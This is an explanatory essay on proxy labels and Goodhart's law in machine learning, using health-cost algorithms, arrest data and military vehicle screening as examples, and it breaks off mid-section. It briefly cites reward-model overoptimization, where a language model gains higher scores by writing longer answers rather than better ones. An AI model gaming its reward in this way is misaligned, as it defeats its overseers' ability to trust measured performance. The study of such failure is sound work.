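# Proxy data in machine learning and defence, and the risks of training on something other than the goal

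## What a model is trained on and what its makers want

Machine learning fits a computer program to data so that it gets better at a task, whereas older methods relied on programmers to write the rules by hand. A proxy is a measurable thing that stands in for something the program's makers want but have not measured. The program can fit only what the data contain. For example, a hospital may have exact records of what each patient cost but poor records of how ill each one was. A program trained on the cost records learns to predict cost, even if the hospital wanted to learn about illness. The problem is harder for armed forces, because they often never find out whether a vehicle was hostile or whether a strike did what its planners intended.

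The goal is the outcome that the makers or users of a system want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy target is the measurable quantity that the system learns to predict or maximise instead. A system can do very well on the proxy target and badly on the goal, and its test scores may not show the difference.

### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

In supervised learning, the usual method for prediction and recognition, developers collect pairs of inputs and outputs. Each pair contains an example of the input the system will receive, such as an X-ray, and the recorded answer, or label, such as a radiologist's diagnosis. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It produces a guess for each input, and a loss function turns the distance between the guess and the label into a penalty. For numerical labels, a common penalty is the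 squared difference, so if the label is 10, a guess of 7 gets a penalty of 9 and a guess of 9 gets a penalty of 1. Training software adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the average penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection, often many times.

Choosing the penalty means deciding what matters. The choices listed in Thomas and Uminsky's *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020) include whether to give partial credit, how to weigh false alarms against misses, and whether many moderate errors are worse than a few very large ones. The paper also quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's textbook definition, which says that a program learns if its performance at a task, as measured by P, improves with experience. The definition does not mention what P is supposed to capture.

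In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions in a game, a simulator or a warehouse, and learns from a reward function that scores its behaviour rather than from labelled right answers. Training makes actions that led to a high total reward more likely. In chess, the designers can score a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so the reward nearly matches the goal. For a robot that should keep a room tidy, someone has to choose what to count, such as objects on the floor, and that count becomes the proxy target.

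Four letters keep these things apart. X stands for the inputs and Y for the recorded label. G is the goal. M is a proxy score on which a person or a training process selects, so that options with a high M get kept, promoted or acted on. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, use G and M in this way, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the relation as

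M = G + ξ,

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the discrepancy between the score and the goal. Google, for instance, once took hours of viewing on YouTube as a sign of how happy people were with the videos they found. M there is hours watched and G is the viewers' satisfaction.

Suppose the commander of an air base wants software to identify vehicles that threaten the base. A contractor trains a model on three years of camera footage. The input X is the footage of a passing vehicle, and the label Y is whether an analyst flagged that vehicle at the time. The goal G is to find the vehicles that actually pose a threat. The model's output M is a score between 0 and 1 for each new vehicle. The guards use this score to decide which vehicles to stop.

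Y and M differ in how people use them, though they are easy to confuse because the model learns to predict Y and its prediction then serves as M. Y is an archived record that nothing happening now can change. Guards use M to decide which cars to stop this afternoon, and drivers can notice which ones are stopped.

Supervised learning also has a smaller gap, which developers know well and can check. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe it in the same notation, with M as the average loss on the training sample and G as the average loss over every case that the same source might produce. Developers want to lower G but can compute only M, because they do not know the full distribution of cases. The standard check is to hold some pairs back, train on the rest, and measure the loss on the held-back pairs.

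That check is sound for what it tests, but people often read too much into it. The held-back pairs come from the same place as the others and carry the same kind of label. If the vehicle model agrees with the analysts on, say, 95% of held-back footage, the contractor has good evidence that it can imitate those analysts at that base. The result does not show whether the analysts were right, or how the model would do at a base in another country. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, points out that any benchmark is a fixed sample from a fixed distribution, so a high score on it cannot show that a model will perform well once the distribution shifts. This limit applies however capable the model is.

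### Why nobody has recorded the goal

The obvious remedy would be to put G in the label column. Usually somebody has thought of that and found it impossible or too expensive, for one or more of these reasons:

- The goal is abstract. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of being a good scientist. Institutions replace it with the impact of a scientist's work and then, since impact is hard to measure too, with the number of citations.
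- It takes years to appear. The American bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting relationships with its customers and settled on cross-selling, the sale of further products to people who already had an account. Under heavy pressure to raise that figure, as Thomas and Uminsky recount, staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts.
- It is rare. Airliners hardly ever collide in the air, so safety analysts who need more than a handful of cases study near misses.
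- Checking it costs too much. To establish that someone had a stroke takes a doctor and a set of tests, and a hospital database holds only the billing codes of people who got that far.
- Someone is hiding it. Criminals conceal their crimes, so police forces count arrests.
- It depends on what would have happened otherwise. A teacher's effect is the difference between what a class learned and what the same class would have learned from somebody else. Nobody can observe the second quantity, and school authorities fall back on test scores.

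The stroke case shows how badly a reasonable-looking label can mislead a model. Thomas and Uminsky take it from work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked for the entries in a medical record that best predict a later stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and a colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none of them makes sense as a cause. The label recorded a stroke only if the person had access to care, chose to see a doctor, received the right tests and ended up with that code on the chart, so the model had largely picked out people who use health care a lot. Insurance, time off work and bias in diagnosis all affect who gets through those steps.

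Several of these problems can affect the same goal. For example, attacks on an air base are rare, attackers hide their intentions, and when guards turn a vehicle away, nobody learns what the driver would have done.

People who adopt a proxy generally know its faults at the time. *How proxies fail* (2013), a blog post by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, describes how that knowledge tends to get lost. Her examples are test scores for learning, share price for the health of a company and value at risk (a statistical estimate of possible losses) for financial danger. At first, the people involved discuss the number's inadequacies in detail. Then they forget, or successors who never had that conversation replace them, and pay comes to depend on the number. O'Neil offers no data for this, but she describes a failure that requires no cheating, in which the organisation forgets that M and G were ever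 different.

### Three meanings of "proxy"

Writers on machine learning use the one word for three different things, and a repair for one of them can leave the others untouched.

A proxy target is a fault in the answer column. The pairs may come from the right place, but Y records something other than G, as the analysts' flags do in the vehicle example. Adding footage of another million vehicles with the analysts' flags would teach the model to imitate the analysts more closely.

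A proxy feature is a part of the input X that correlates with a trait the model is not given, as a postcode can stand in for race. If a developer deletes the race column from a set of loan applications but keeps the postcodes, the model can still use them to infer race. This can happen even when the labels in the dataset are correct. At the air base, the province on a number plate would be a proxy feature for religion if most people from that province shared one.

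Substitute data are input-label pairs from a setting other than the one where the model will be used, such as a simulation, a set of computer-generated images or another region. The labels may be true and may record exactly what the makers want, but for that other setting. If the contractor had no footage from the base and instead used footage of vehicles on a desert test range, with actors driving the hostile ones, every label would be right, but the model might learn what hostility looks like when actors perform it on an empty road.

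This discussion covers proxy targets and substitute data but not proxy features, which mostly raise questions of discrimination and have a large literature of their own. A single system can easily combine a proxy target with substitute data. For example, if the contractor trains on analysts' flags from a different base, new footage from the right base would fix the substitute data but not the proxy target.

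### Goodhart's law

Some proxies match the goal poorly from the start. Goodhart's law concerns proxies that matched it well until people began to use them.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, joined the Bank of England in 1968. The Bank asked him to find out whether incomes and interest rates reliably predicted how much money people held. His results, published in 1970, suggested a fairly stable relationship. The Bank used them as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending in 1971, because officials could steer the quantity of money through interest rates alone if the relationship held. In 1972 and 1973, bank lending and broad money, the measure that includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the relationship allowed. Goodhart (1997) writes in *Whither Now?* that his equation broke down within a couple of years of his estimating it. The equation for narrow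 money, which was not the Bank's preferred guide, kept working during the same period.

Goodhart noticed that other developed countries had similar trouble, and that the equation that failed most clearly was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. He turned this into a law in *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975), a paper for a conference in Sydney, and later called it a "jocular footnote". The law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still uses this wording.

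This was thin evidence for a general law, because it came from only a few countries over a few disturbed years. Even the British breakdown has rival explanations. Critics blamed loose monetary policy, while Goodhart attributes much of it to a rule change that led banks to compete for deposits by offering higher interest. The pattern looks like more than coincidence because, within each country, the measure that officials used to guide policy behaved differently from the measures they ignored. The Reserve Bank of Australia's 1986 paper *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* reports the same contrast from a later study of several developed economies, and suggests that people respond differently to a quantity once it becomes a target.

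The best-known version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". She credited the name to Keith Hoskin, who had published a very similar sentence the year before. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more it becomes what everyone expects.

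The two sentences differ in meaning as well as style. Goodhart's is about a relationship between two quantities, such as the stock of money and national income. When that relationship breaks down, predictions based on it fail, but the money figures can still be an accurate count of money. Strathern's is about a measure that no longer measures what it should. Goodhart also wrote "tend to", while Strathern's version has no exceptions. (In his own 1997 recollection, Goodhart also dropped the hedge and named a government as the source of the pressure.) The hedge is worth keeping because many targets remain tolerable measures.

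Hennessy and Goodhart work with the original wording of Goodhart's law. In their model, a statistician has clean historical data, with true inputs X and true outcomes Y, and fits an equation that predicts Y from X. She then publishes the equation. The people it will score want a high prediction, so they alter their inputs at some cost to themselves. The more weight the equation gives an input, the more they gain by altering it. The historical labels were all correct and the relationship between X and Y was real, but it stopped holding because it was used to score people.

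Using Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law, Thomas and Uminsky argue that deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, is by definition a process in which a measure is the target. That is a fair description of a loss function. But the law need not apply equally to every trained model, because archived labels do not change when a model fits them, and analysts who flagged vehicles three years ago cannot react to software that came later. Training can still cause overfitting, in which a model fits the accidents of its sample so closely that it does worse on new cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this as an instance of the law. Much of the remaining trouble begins when the model's scores start to influence decisions.

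Manheim and Garrabrant complain that writers have stretched the term until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. Their own definition, which combines Goodhart's wording with Strathern's, is that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. The statistical relationship comes from Goodhart, and the idea of a goal comes from Strathern. The definition does not specify how the collapse happens, and they distinguish four mechanisms, only one of which requires an opponent.

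## Errors in the label: predicting the wrong thing accurately

Suppose a hospital uses the squared penalty to train a model to predict what each patient will cost next year. Some patients have identical records but go on to cost different amounts. The model must make the same prediction for all of them, and the prediction with the lowest average penalty is the average of their costs. If three such patients cost $2,000, $3,000 and $10,000, the best prediction is $5,000. Statisticians write this average as E[Y|X], the expected value of the label Y (here, cost) given the input X (the patient's record). With enough data, a flexible model gets very close to it.

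If the hospital wanted to know how much care people need, it should have asked for E[G|X], the average of the goal among the same patients. With need expressed in dollars, so that the subtraction makes sense, the two averages differ as follows:

E[Y|X] = E[G|X] + E[Y − G|X].

The last term is the average error in the label among patients with that record, and it does not depend on the number of training examples. Training on ten times as many patients would let the model estimate E[Y|X] more precisely, but that would bring its predictions closer to the wrong number. A test on held-back patients would not reveal this, because their labels contain the same error.

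### Random error and label bias

Sometimes the last term is zero. If a billing clerk's typing errors make the recorded amount too high as often as too low, for every kind of patient, the errors cancel out on average. The labels are noisy, but E[Y|X] equals E[G|X], so collecting more data is a remedy.

Random mistakes in yes-or-no labels move scores towards the middle but do little harm to a ranking. Suppose an analyst at the air base gives the wrong answer for one vehicle in ten, whatever the vehicle. If 60% of one type of vehicle are hostile, the analyst will flag 58% of that type, and if 20% of another type are hostile, the analyst will flag 26%. The more dangerous type still ranks first.

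Label bias is a systematic difference between the recorded label and the thing it stands for, and it can change who ranks above whom. Suppose a health system spends $1,000 per unit of need on one group of people and $700 on another. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives a person in the first group with a need of 8 a score of 8,000, and a person in the second group with a need of 10 a score of 7,000, so the healthier person ranks higher. Someone in the second group would have to reach a need of about 11.4 to get the same score.

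The usual statistics would not look alarming. If each group has ten people, one at each level of need from 1 to 10, the correlation between cost and need is 0.93, and the ranking within each group is exactly right. But if a care programme fills three places by predicted cost, all three go to the people in the first group with needs of 10, 9 and 8, and the person in the second group with a need of 10 gets nothing. This can happen even if the data has no column for group, because the second group's past bills already reflect the lower rate of spending.

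Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) define this bias in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*. When the goal causes the label, as illness causes spending, the label is biased if it still depends on a person's group once the goal is held fixed. The label in the example is biased because people with a need of exactly 10 have a label of 10,000 or 7,000 depending on their group. They also warn that fitting a separate model to each group, a common fairness repair, can backfire. Each model predicts its own group's spending more accurately, so the scores reproduce the difference in spending between groups.

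Label bias is common because many labels record what an institution did. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of arrest records, which over-represent poorer neighbourhoods because police patrol them more. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) describes a British welfare department that wanted to find fraud. Proving fraud requires knowing what the claimant intended, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label, which grouped honest mistakes with deceit.

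### Health costs as a measure of illness

The best-documented case of label bias comes from American health care. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and extra attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so they use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people a year in the United States.

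*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the largest of these tools at an academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically flagged patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

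Outsiders rarely see a commercial tool's inputs, its scores and what later happened to the people it scored. The researchers had all of these, along with medical records they used to measure illness separately from the bills. They counted each patient's active chronic conditions and looked at blood pressure and laboratory tests for the severity of diabetes, kidney failure, anaemia and high cholesterol.

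At the 97th percentile of the tool's scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Yet the tool predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

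The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, jobs and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, a model that predicted these costs accurately would underestimate how ill Black patients were.

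To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure measures the size of the disparity, but a better model would not necessarily reach it, because the swaps used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which could not be known in advance.

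The researchers then tested different labels. They trained three new models on two thirds of the patients, changing only the label, and examined the highest-scoring 3% of the remaining patients.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
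| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The models differ by only about four percentage points in how much cost or illness they find, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles. A developer who compared the three models by overall accuracy would find them all acceptable and have little reason to think the choice mattered much.

Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected very little. They could consult health records, but the tool's scores determined which patients' records they looked at. Of the patients enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. If it had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, 29.2% would have been Black.

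The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data on 3,695,943 patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that kept the inputs and training process but used a label combining health and cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

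The new labels are still proxies. A chronic condition is recorded only if someone diagnoses it, so the count probably misses more illness among people who see doctors less. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025), a study of payments under the American public insurance scheme for older people, gives this as a reason its estimates of racial disparities are probably too low. The laboratory results partly avoid this problem because they do not depend on how a doctor codes a diagnosis, but somebody still has to order the test.

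In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), Mullainathan and Obermeyer had already argued that health data have this problem in both the inputs and the labels. The stroke model described earlier had both faults, because its inputs and its label depended on who had received care. A model trained on such data can reproduce or even magnify the errors in the records. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), they add that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

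### When extra inputs make the prediction worse

Many developers give a model every input they have, which is known as the "kitchen sink" approach. They expect useful inputs to improve the predictions and training to ignore the rest. This works well for predicting the label, but Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that it can worsen predictions of the goal.

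Their main example is a court that wants to know who will commit another crime but has a model that predicts who will be arrested again. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of them. If the neighbourhood itself has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future. But they are more likely to be arrested, because their neighbourhood is still heavily policed. A model that uses the neighbourhood as an input therefore raises the risk score of the person who poses less risk.

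Leaving out an extra input is guaranteed to reduce the average squared error on the goal if two conditions hold. Among cases with the same values for the other inputs, the extra input must go up with the label and down with the goal, or the reverse. The prediction must also change linearly with the extra input. The same holds if the input is unrelated to the goal but still affects the prediction.

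The algebra shows where this comes from. Suppose the model's prediction rises by c for each unit of the extra input, while the goal rises by g. Adding the input changes the average squared error on the goal by

(c² − 2cg) × V,

where V is the average variance of the extra input among cases that otherwise look the same. If c is 0.4 and g is −0.1, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24, so the error grows. It also grows if g is 0.1, because 0.16 − 0.08 is still positive. An input can therefore do harm even when it moves the label and the goal in the same direction, if the goal responds less than half as strongly. And if the label differs from the goal only by random noise, c equals g, the bracket is negative and the extra input helps. The usual advice thus holds for noisy labels and can fail for biased ones.

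Developers can calculate c from their data, but they would need data on the goal to calculate g. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had this problem when they studied 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. They had real data on later arrests but not on reoffending, so they simulated reoffending under different assumptions. Leaving out the location of the arrest improved the predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than similar people elsewhere, and worsened them if those people were sufficiently more likely to offend. The choice of inputs therefore depended on a theory of how arrests happen.

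They had firmer evidence from health care, because the synthetic version of the original records that Obermeyer and colleagues released includes illness as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 inputs, including past spending and demographic details, and the other using only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model enrolled more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. It also enrolled more Black patients. Both models were trained on the wrong label, but the smaller one had less information about why two equally ill people might cost different amounts.

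The contractor at the air base could make the same mistake. If analysts watched one road more closely than the others, they would flag vehicles on that road more often for the same behaviour. Giving the model a record of which camera took the footage would help it predict flags but could make it worse at finding threats.

### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Problems with a label can also come from what people did before anyone recorded the outcome. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for tracing these problems, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects among the inputs, the human decision, the goal and the label. The diagram also includes things that the decision maker knew but the model cannot see, such as what a social worker heard on the telephone.

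The most important arrow runs from the decision to the outcome. Some tasks do not have one. If a model estimates the nutrients in a meal, its guess does not change the meal. But a decision to treat a patient, grant a loan or investigate a family can change what happens next. Guerdan and colleagues identify five sources of bias, and only the first can affect both kinds of task:

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the label and the goal, as when rearrest stands in for reoffending.
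- Intervention effects arise when the earlier decision changed the outcome. A treatment programme, for example, can raise a patient's costs while improving their health.
- Selective labels are outcomes recorded only for people about whom someone made a particular choice, such as defendants whom a judge released.
- Selection bias arises when earlier decision makers treated some kinds of people differently, so that the records contain too many or too few of them.
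- Confounding arises when something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome.

Missing outcomes and unrecorded reasons often occur together. A judge who refuses bail to most defendants of a certain type leaves few recorded outcomes for that type, and may have had reasons that are not in the file.

Guerdan and colleagues divide model-building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data will stand for the goal. In the prediction step, they fit a model to that data. Held-out data can test only the prediction step, because nobody has the true values needed to test the measurement step. Developers who use a label unchanged have still taken the measurement step, by assuming that the label Y equals the goal G. Guerdan and colleagues list five published methods for combining human and machine judgement that rely on this assumption.

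In the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues devised for child-welfare software, developers imagine a model that predicts the label without error, then list the worries that remain. For example, a model that perfectly predicted analysts' flags at an air base would repeat every false alarm and miss every attacker the analysts would have missed. Better cameras and a larger neural network would solve neither problem. The test costs nothing, but it finds only the problems that the participants can think of.

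### True labels from the wrong circumstances

A label can be correct and still mislead. In the 1990s, Rich Caruana, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died, which hospitals record reliably. A neural network predicted deaths well, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

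Because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, doctors often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses this case to define target specification bias, a separate kind of error in which the quantity decision makers want to predict differs from the quantity that even perfect labels would record. The doctors wanted to predict a counterfactual outcome, what would happen to each patient if everyone received the same care, but the data recorded what happened when patients with asthma received more care.

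Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die under ordinary care and 5% would die in intensive care, while 10% of other patients die under ordinary care. If every asthmatic goes to intensive care, an accurate model will predict a 5% risk for asthmatics and 10% for the others. A hospital that admitted the patients with the highest predicted risk would send the asthmatics home, where their risk would be at least 20%.

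Tal separates this from label bias because nobody miscounted the deaths. Data from more patients at the same hospital would not reveal the error, since its doctors would still treat asthmatics the same way. To collect labels that directly matched the doctors' question, the hospital would have to withhold special care from asthmatics, which would be unethical. The problem was discovered only because a program produced rules that people could read, and the researchers discussed them with doctors.

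Tal argues that a label is only a stand-in for the quantity people want, and that recording the stand-in accurately does not make it the same as that quantity. This answers the objection that machine learning is only meant to predict what actually happens, which this model did. The objection still has some force, because labels that are wrong for a decision can be right for a forecast. The model would have been suitable if the hospital had wanted to forecast next year's deaths under its existing practice, but it became dangerous when somebody proposed using it to change that practice.

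Tal suggests borrowing from the science of measurement. The official definition of a second assumes a caesium atom that nothing disturbs, and no laboratory can provide one. Physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and report the remaining uncertainty. Developers of medical models could likewise say what they want to hold equal between patients, estimate how far the real data depart from it, and report accuracy against that standard. This would be much harder for developers than for physicists, who can change the conditions around a clock and measure the effect.

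### Checking a label before using it

*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) examines how data scientists choose a label, weighing its validity against how well a model can predict it. In one of its examples, researchers who estimate poverty from satellite images often describe the task as "predicting poverty" rather than measuring it, which draws attention to the model's score and away from whether the label captures poverty at all.

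Coston proposes a statistical test of whether a model is mainly predicting something it ought not to, such as an applicant's race. Developers specify this forbidden quantity and one or more acceptable proxies for the goal, such as a student's later grades. The test adjusts the model's scores to suit each outcome and compares the prediction errors. The model passes only if it predicts every acceptable proxy better than the forbidden quantity, by more than chance would explain. In an example about university admissions, the model passed for gender but not for race. A pass is evidence that the model is not mainly predicting the forbidden quantity, but a failure is inconclusive.

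The test is practical because it does not require measuring the true goal, but it works only if the proxies treated as acceptable really are acceptable. The health-cost tool could well have passed with cost as the acceptable proxy and race as the forbidden quantity, because a tool can predict cost better than it predicts race and still underestimate the needs of Black patients. Coston recommends using the test alongside other checks of validity.

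Comparing several candidate labels would have been more useful there. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) applies a method called AEquity to the health-cost problem. It compares total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels, using a race-balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. The paper reports that a sample of this size was enough to identify the least biased label. A hospital could therefore make the comparison before paying for a full model, as long as the candidates included a more direct measure of illness.

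*RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical decision software before hospitals use it, sets three conditions for an independent measure of need:

- It must not be calculated from the training label or from the inputs used to construct that label.
- A clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than of how much care people use.
- It must come from outside the data that feed the model.

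By these conditions, the laboratory tests in the health-cost study are better evidence than the count of chronic conditions, because the tool's inputs already included diagnosis codes. If no available measure meets all three, *RISED* treats the result as information only and tells the hospital to find a better measure.

*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a label, and that the real objection to cost is ethical. A check that looked only at the correlation between cost and illness across all patients could plausibly have approved it, since sicker people cost more on average. But Obermeyer and colleagues used ordinary statistics to find the problem, by comparing illness between groups of patients with the same score, so a validity check has to test whether the label means the same thing for everyone.

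Sometimes no available label is good enough. *proxymate* (2026) describes tests for proxy outcomes and warns that even a strongly correlated proxy can give systematically wrong estimates. In two of the six applications it reports, the tests rejected every candidate proxy. One of those rejections stopped an organisation from using a personalisation model it had trained on biased outcomes.

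## Why selecting on a proxy separates it from the goal

A proxy can pass every check on past data and still fail once people start choosing whatever scores highest. The checks show how it behaves in ordinary cases, but the highest-scoring cases are rarely ordinary. How badly it fails depends partly on optimisation pressure, which is how hard a person or a training process pushes for a high score. Searching through a billion designs applies far more pressure than picking the best of five candidates.

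Manheim and Garrabrant call their four mechanisms regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can affect the same proxy at once, but they require different fixes.

### Regressional failure: high scores contain lucky errors

A high proxy score can come from a high goal value or from an error that raises the score, and usually comes from some of each. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for large errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The players will be very tall, but not as good as their height suggests, because height is only one of the things that make a good player.

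A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Take M = G + ξ, and suppose that the goal G follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The error ξ also follows a normal distribution, with an average of 0 and a variance of s². It is independent of G, so good and bad options are equally likely to get an error of any given size. If an option scores m and its goal value is g, its error must be m − g. The probability of that combination is proportional to

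exp(−g²/2) × exp(−(m − g)²/(2s²)).

This is largest where g² + (m − g)²/s² is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives g = (m − g)/s², so g = m/(1 + s²). As a function of g, the expression is another bell curve, and a bell curve peaks at its average, so

E[G | M = m] = m/(1 + s²).

With s = 1, an option that scores 4 has an expected goal value of 2. The other 2 points are, on average, error.

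By the same formula, an option that scores 4 is still a better choice than one that scores 2, whose expected goal value is only 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable with any inexact measure, but on its own it makes high-scoring options worse than their scores suggest, not harmful to choose.

*Embedded Agency* describes this form as probably the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule, which here means marking each score down according to how noisy it is. This can change the ranking only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 4 with an error variance of 1 is marked down to 2, while a score of 3 with an error variance of 0.25 is marked down to 2.4. Estimating those variances requires at least a little data on the goal.

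### Extremal failure: leaving the familiar range

People learn how a proxy relates to a goal from the cases they have seen. Pressure for high proxy scores can lead them to cases unlike any of those, where the relationship is different.

Sometimes the learned relationship is too simple. Suppose the benefit of a drug at dose d is 10d − d², and researchers have tried only doses between 0 and 1. A straight line, 9d, fits their results to within a quarter of a point. A program that uses this line to find the dose with the highest predicted benefit will pick the highest dose allowed. At a dose of 10, the line predicts a benefit of 90, but the real benefit is zero.

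In other cases the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low when the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. Their readings may predict storm damage accurately in ordinary weather but not in hurricanes. Marking down the scores, as in the regressional case, does not help, because the data from ordinary weather contain no sign of the change. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

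### Causal failure: acting on the score

Causal failure arises when somebody intervenes to raise a score and the intervention breaks the score's connection with the goal. This differs from selection, which leaves the candidates as they were, as when a coach picks tall players without making anybody taller. For example, a company might use an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If it builds many in the same area, they slow the wind, and the model no longer applies. The company had good data and understood them correctly, but the data came from a landscape without windmills.

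A proxy and a goal are often correlated only because something else causes both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a language model's longer answers tend to be better because informative answers take more words. A model that learns to write longer answers will then get higher scores without becoming more informative. The crudest way to raise a score is to change it directly, as when a teacher alters grades.

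Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi show in *On the strength of goodhart's law* that a model that ignores the causal structure of its data can end up with a proxy that departs from the goal. They distinguish three such structures, including the familiar hidden common cause. Held-back data cannot reveal this problem if nobody intervened when the data were collected.

### Adversarial failure: people with other aims

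The usual example of adversarial failure is a story, possibly untrue, from colonial India. The British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The reward gave the breeders a reason to care about the measure, dead cobras, but not the goal, fewer live ones.

Adversarial failure can happen without anyone tampering with a score. Suppose an employer hires on interview performance, which reflects skill plus charm, and a recruitment firm earns a secret bonus for placing graduates of one college. The firm can put forward that college's most charming graduates alongside awkward graduates of other colleges. The employer uses the same interview as before and mostly hires from the favoured college. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as an agent who sees the decision maker's selection criterion before choosing its own.

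Hennessy and Goodhart calculate how much people will alter their inputs when they know the scoring equation and altering an input is costly. Suppose a bank's credit score rises by w for each unit of some input, and raising the input by a units costs an applicant ka²/2. If a point of score is worth one unit of cost, the applicant's best choice is a = w/k, which adds w²/k to the score and costs w²/(2k). With w = 2 and k = 4, every applicant raises the input by half a unit and gains one point at a cost of 0.5.

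If the bank knows this, it can subtract one point from every score, and its predictions are accurate again. (If the cost of altering an input depends on the percentage change, the bank has to reduce the weights instead.) But applicants still have to alter their inputs, because anyone who stopped would score a point too low. Each applicant therefore bears a cost of 0.5 and gains no advantage. Hennessy and Goodhart find that a statistician who cares only about accuracy will give the inputs more weight than a planner who also counted the applicants' costs, because the statistician has no reason to prevent this waste.

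The ranking doesn't change in this example because everyone inflates their score by the same amount. If one applicant had a k of 1 instead of 4, that applicant would gain four points rather than one, and the score would partly measure how easily each applicant can game it. Hennessy and Goodhart cite earlier work in which such differences make it impossible to remove the bias completely. The correction also depends on knowing k, which an enemy has good reason to hide.

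### Why rare, large errors matter

The regressional calculation assumed normal errors, which are rarely very large. With a standard deviation of 1, an error above 6 occurs about once in a billion cases. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error falls much more slowly as its size increases. Under a power law, for example, the chance of an error larger than x might fall in proportion to 1/x³, so doubling x makes such an error only eight times rarer.

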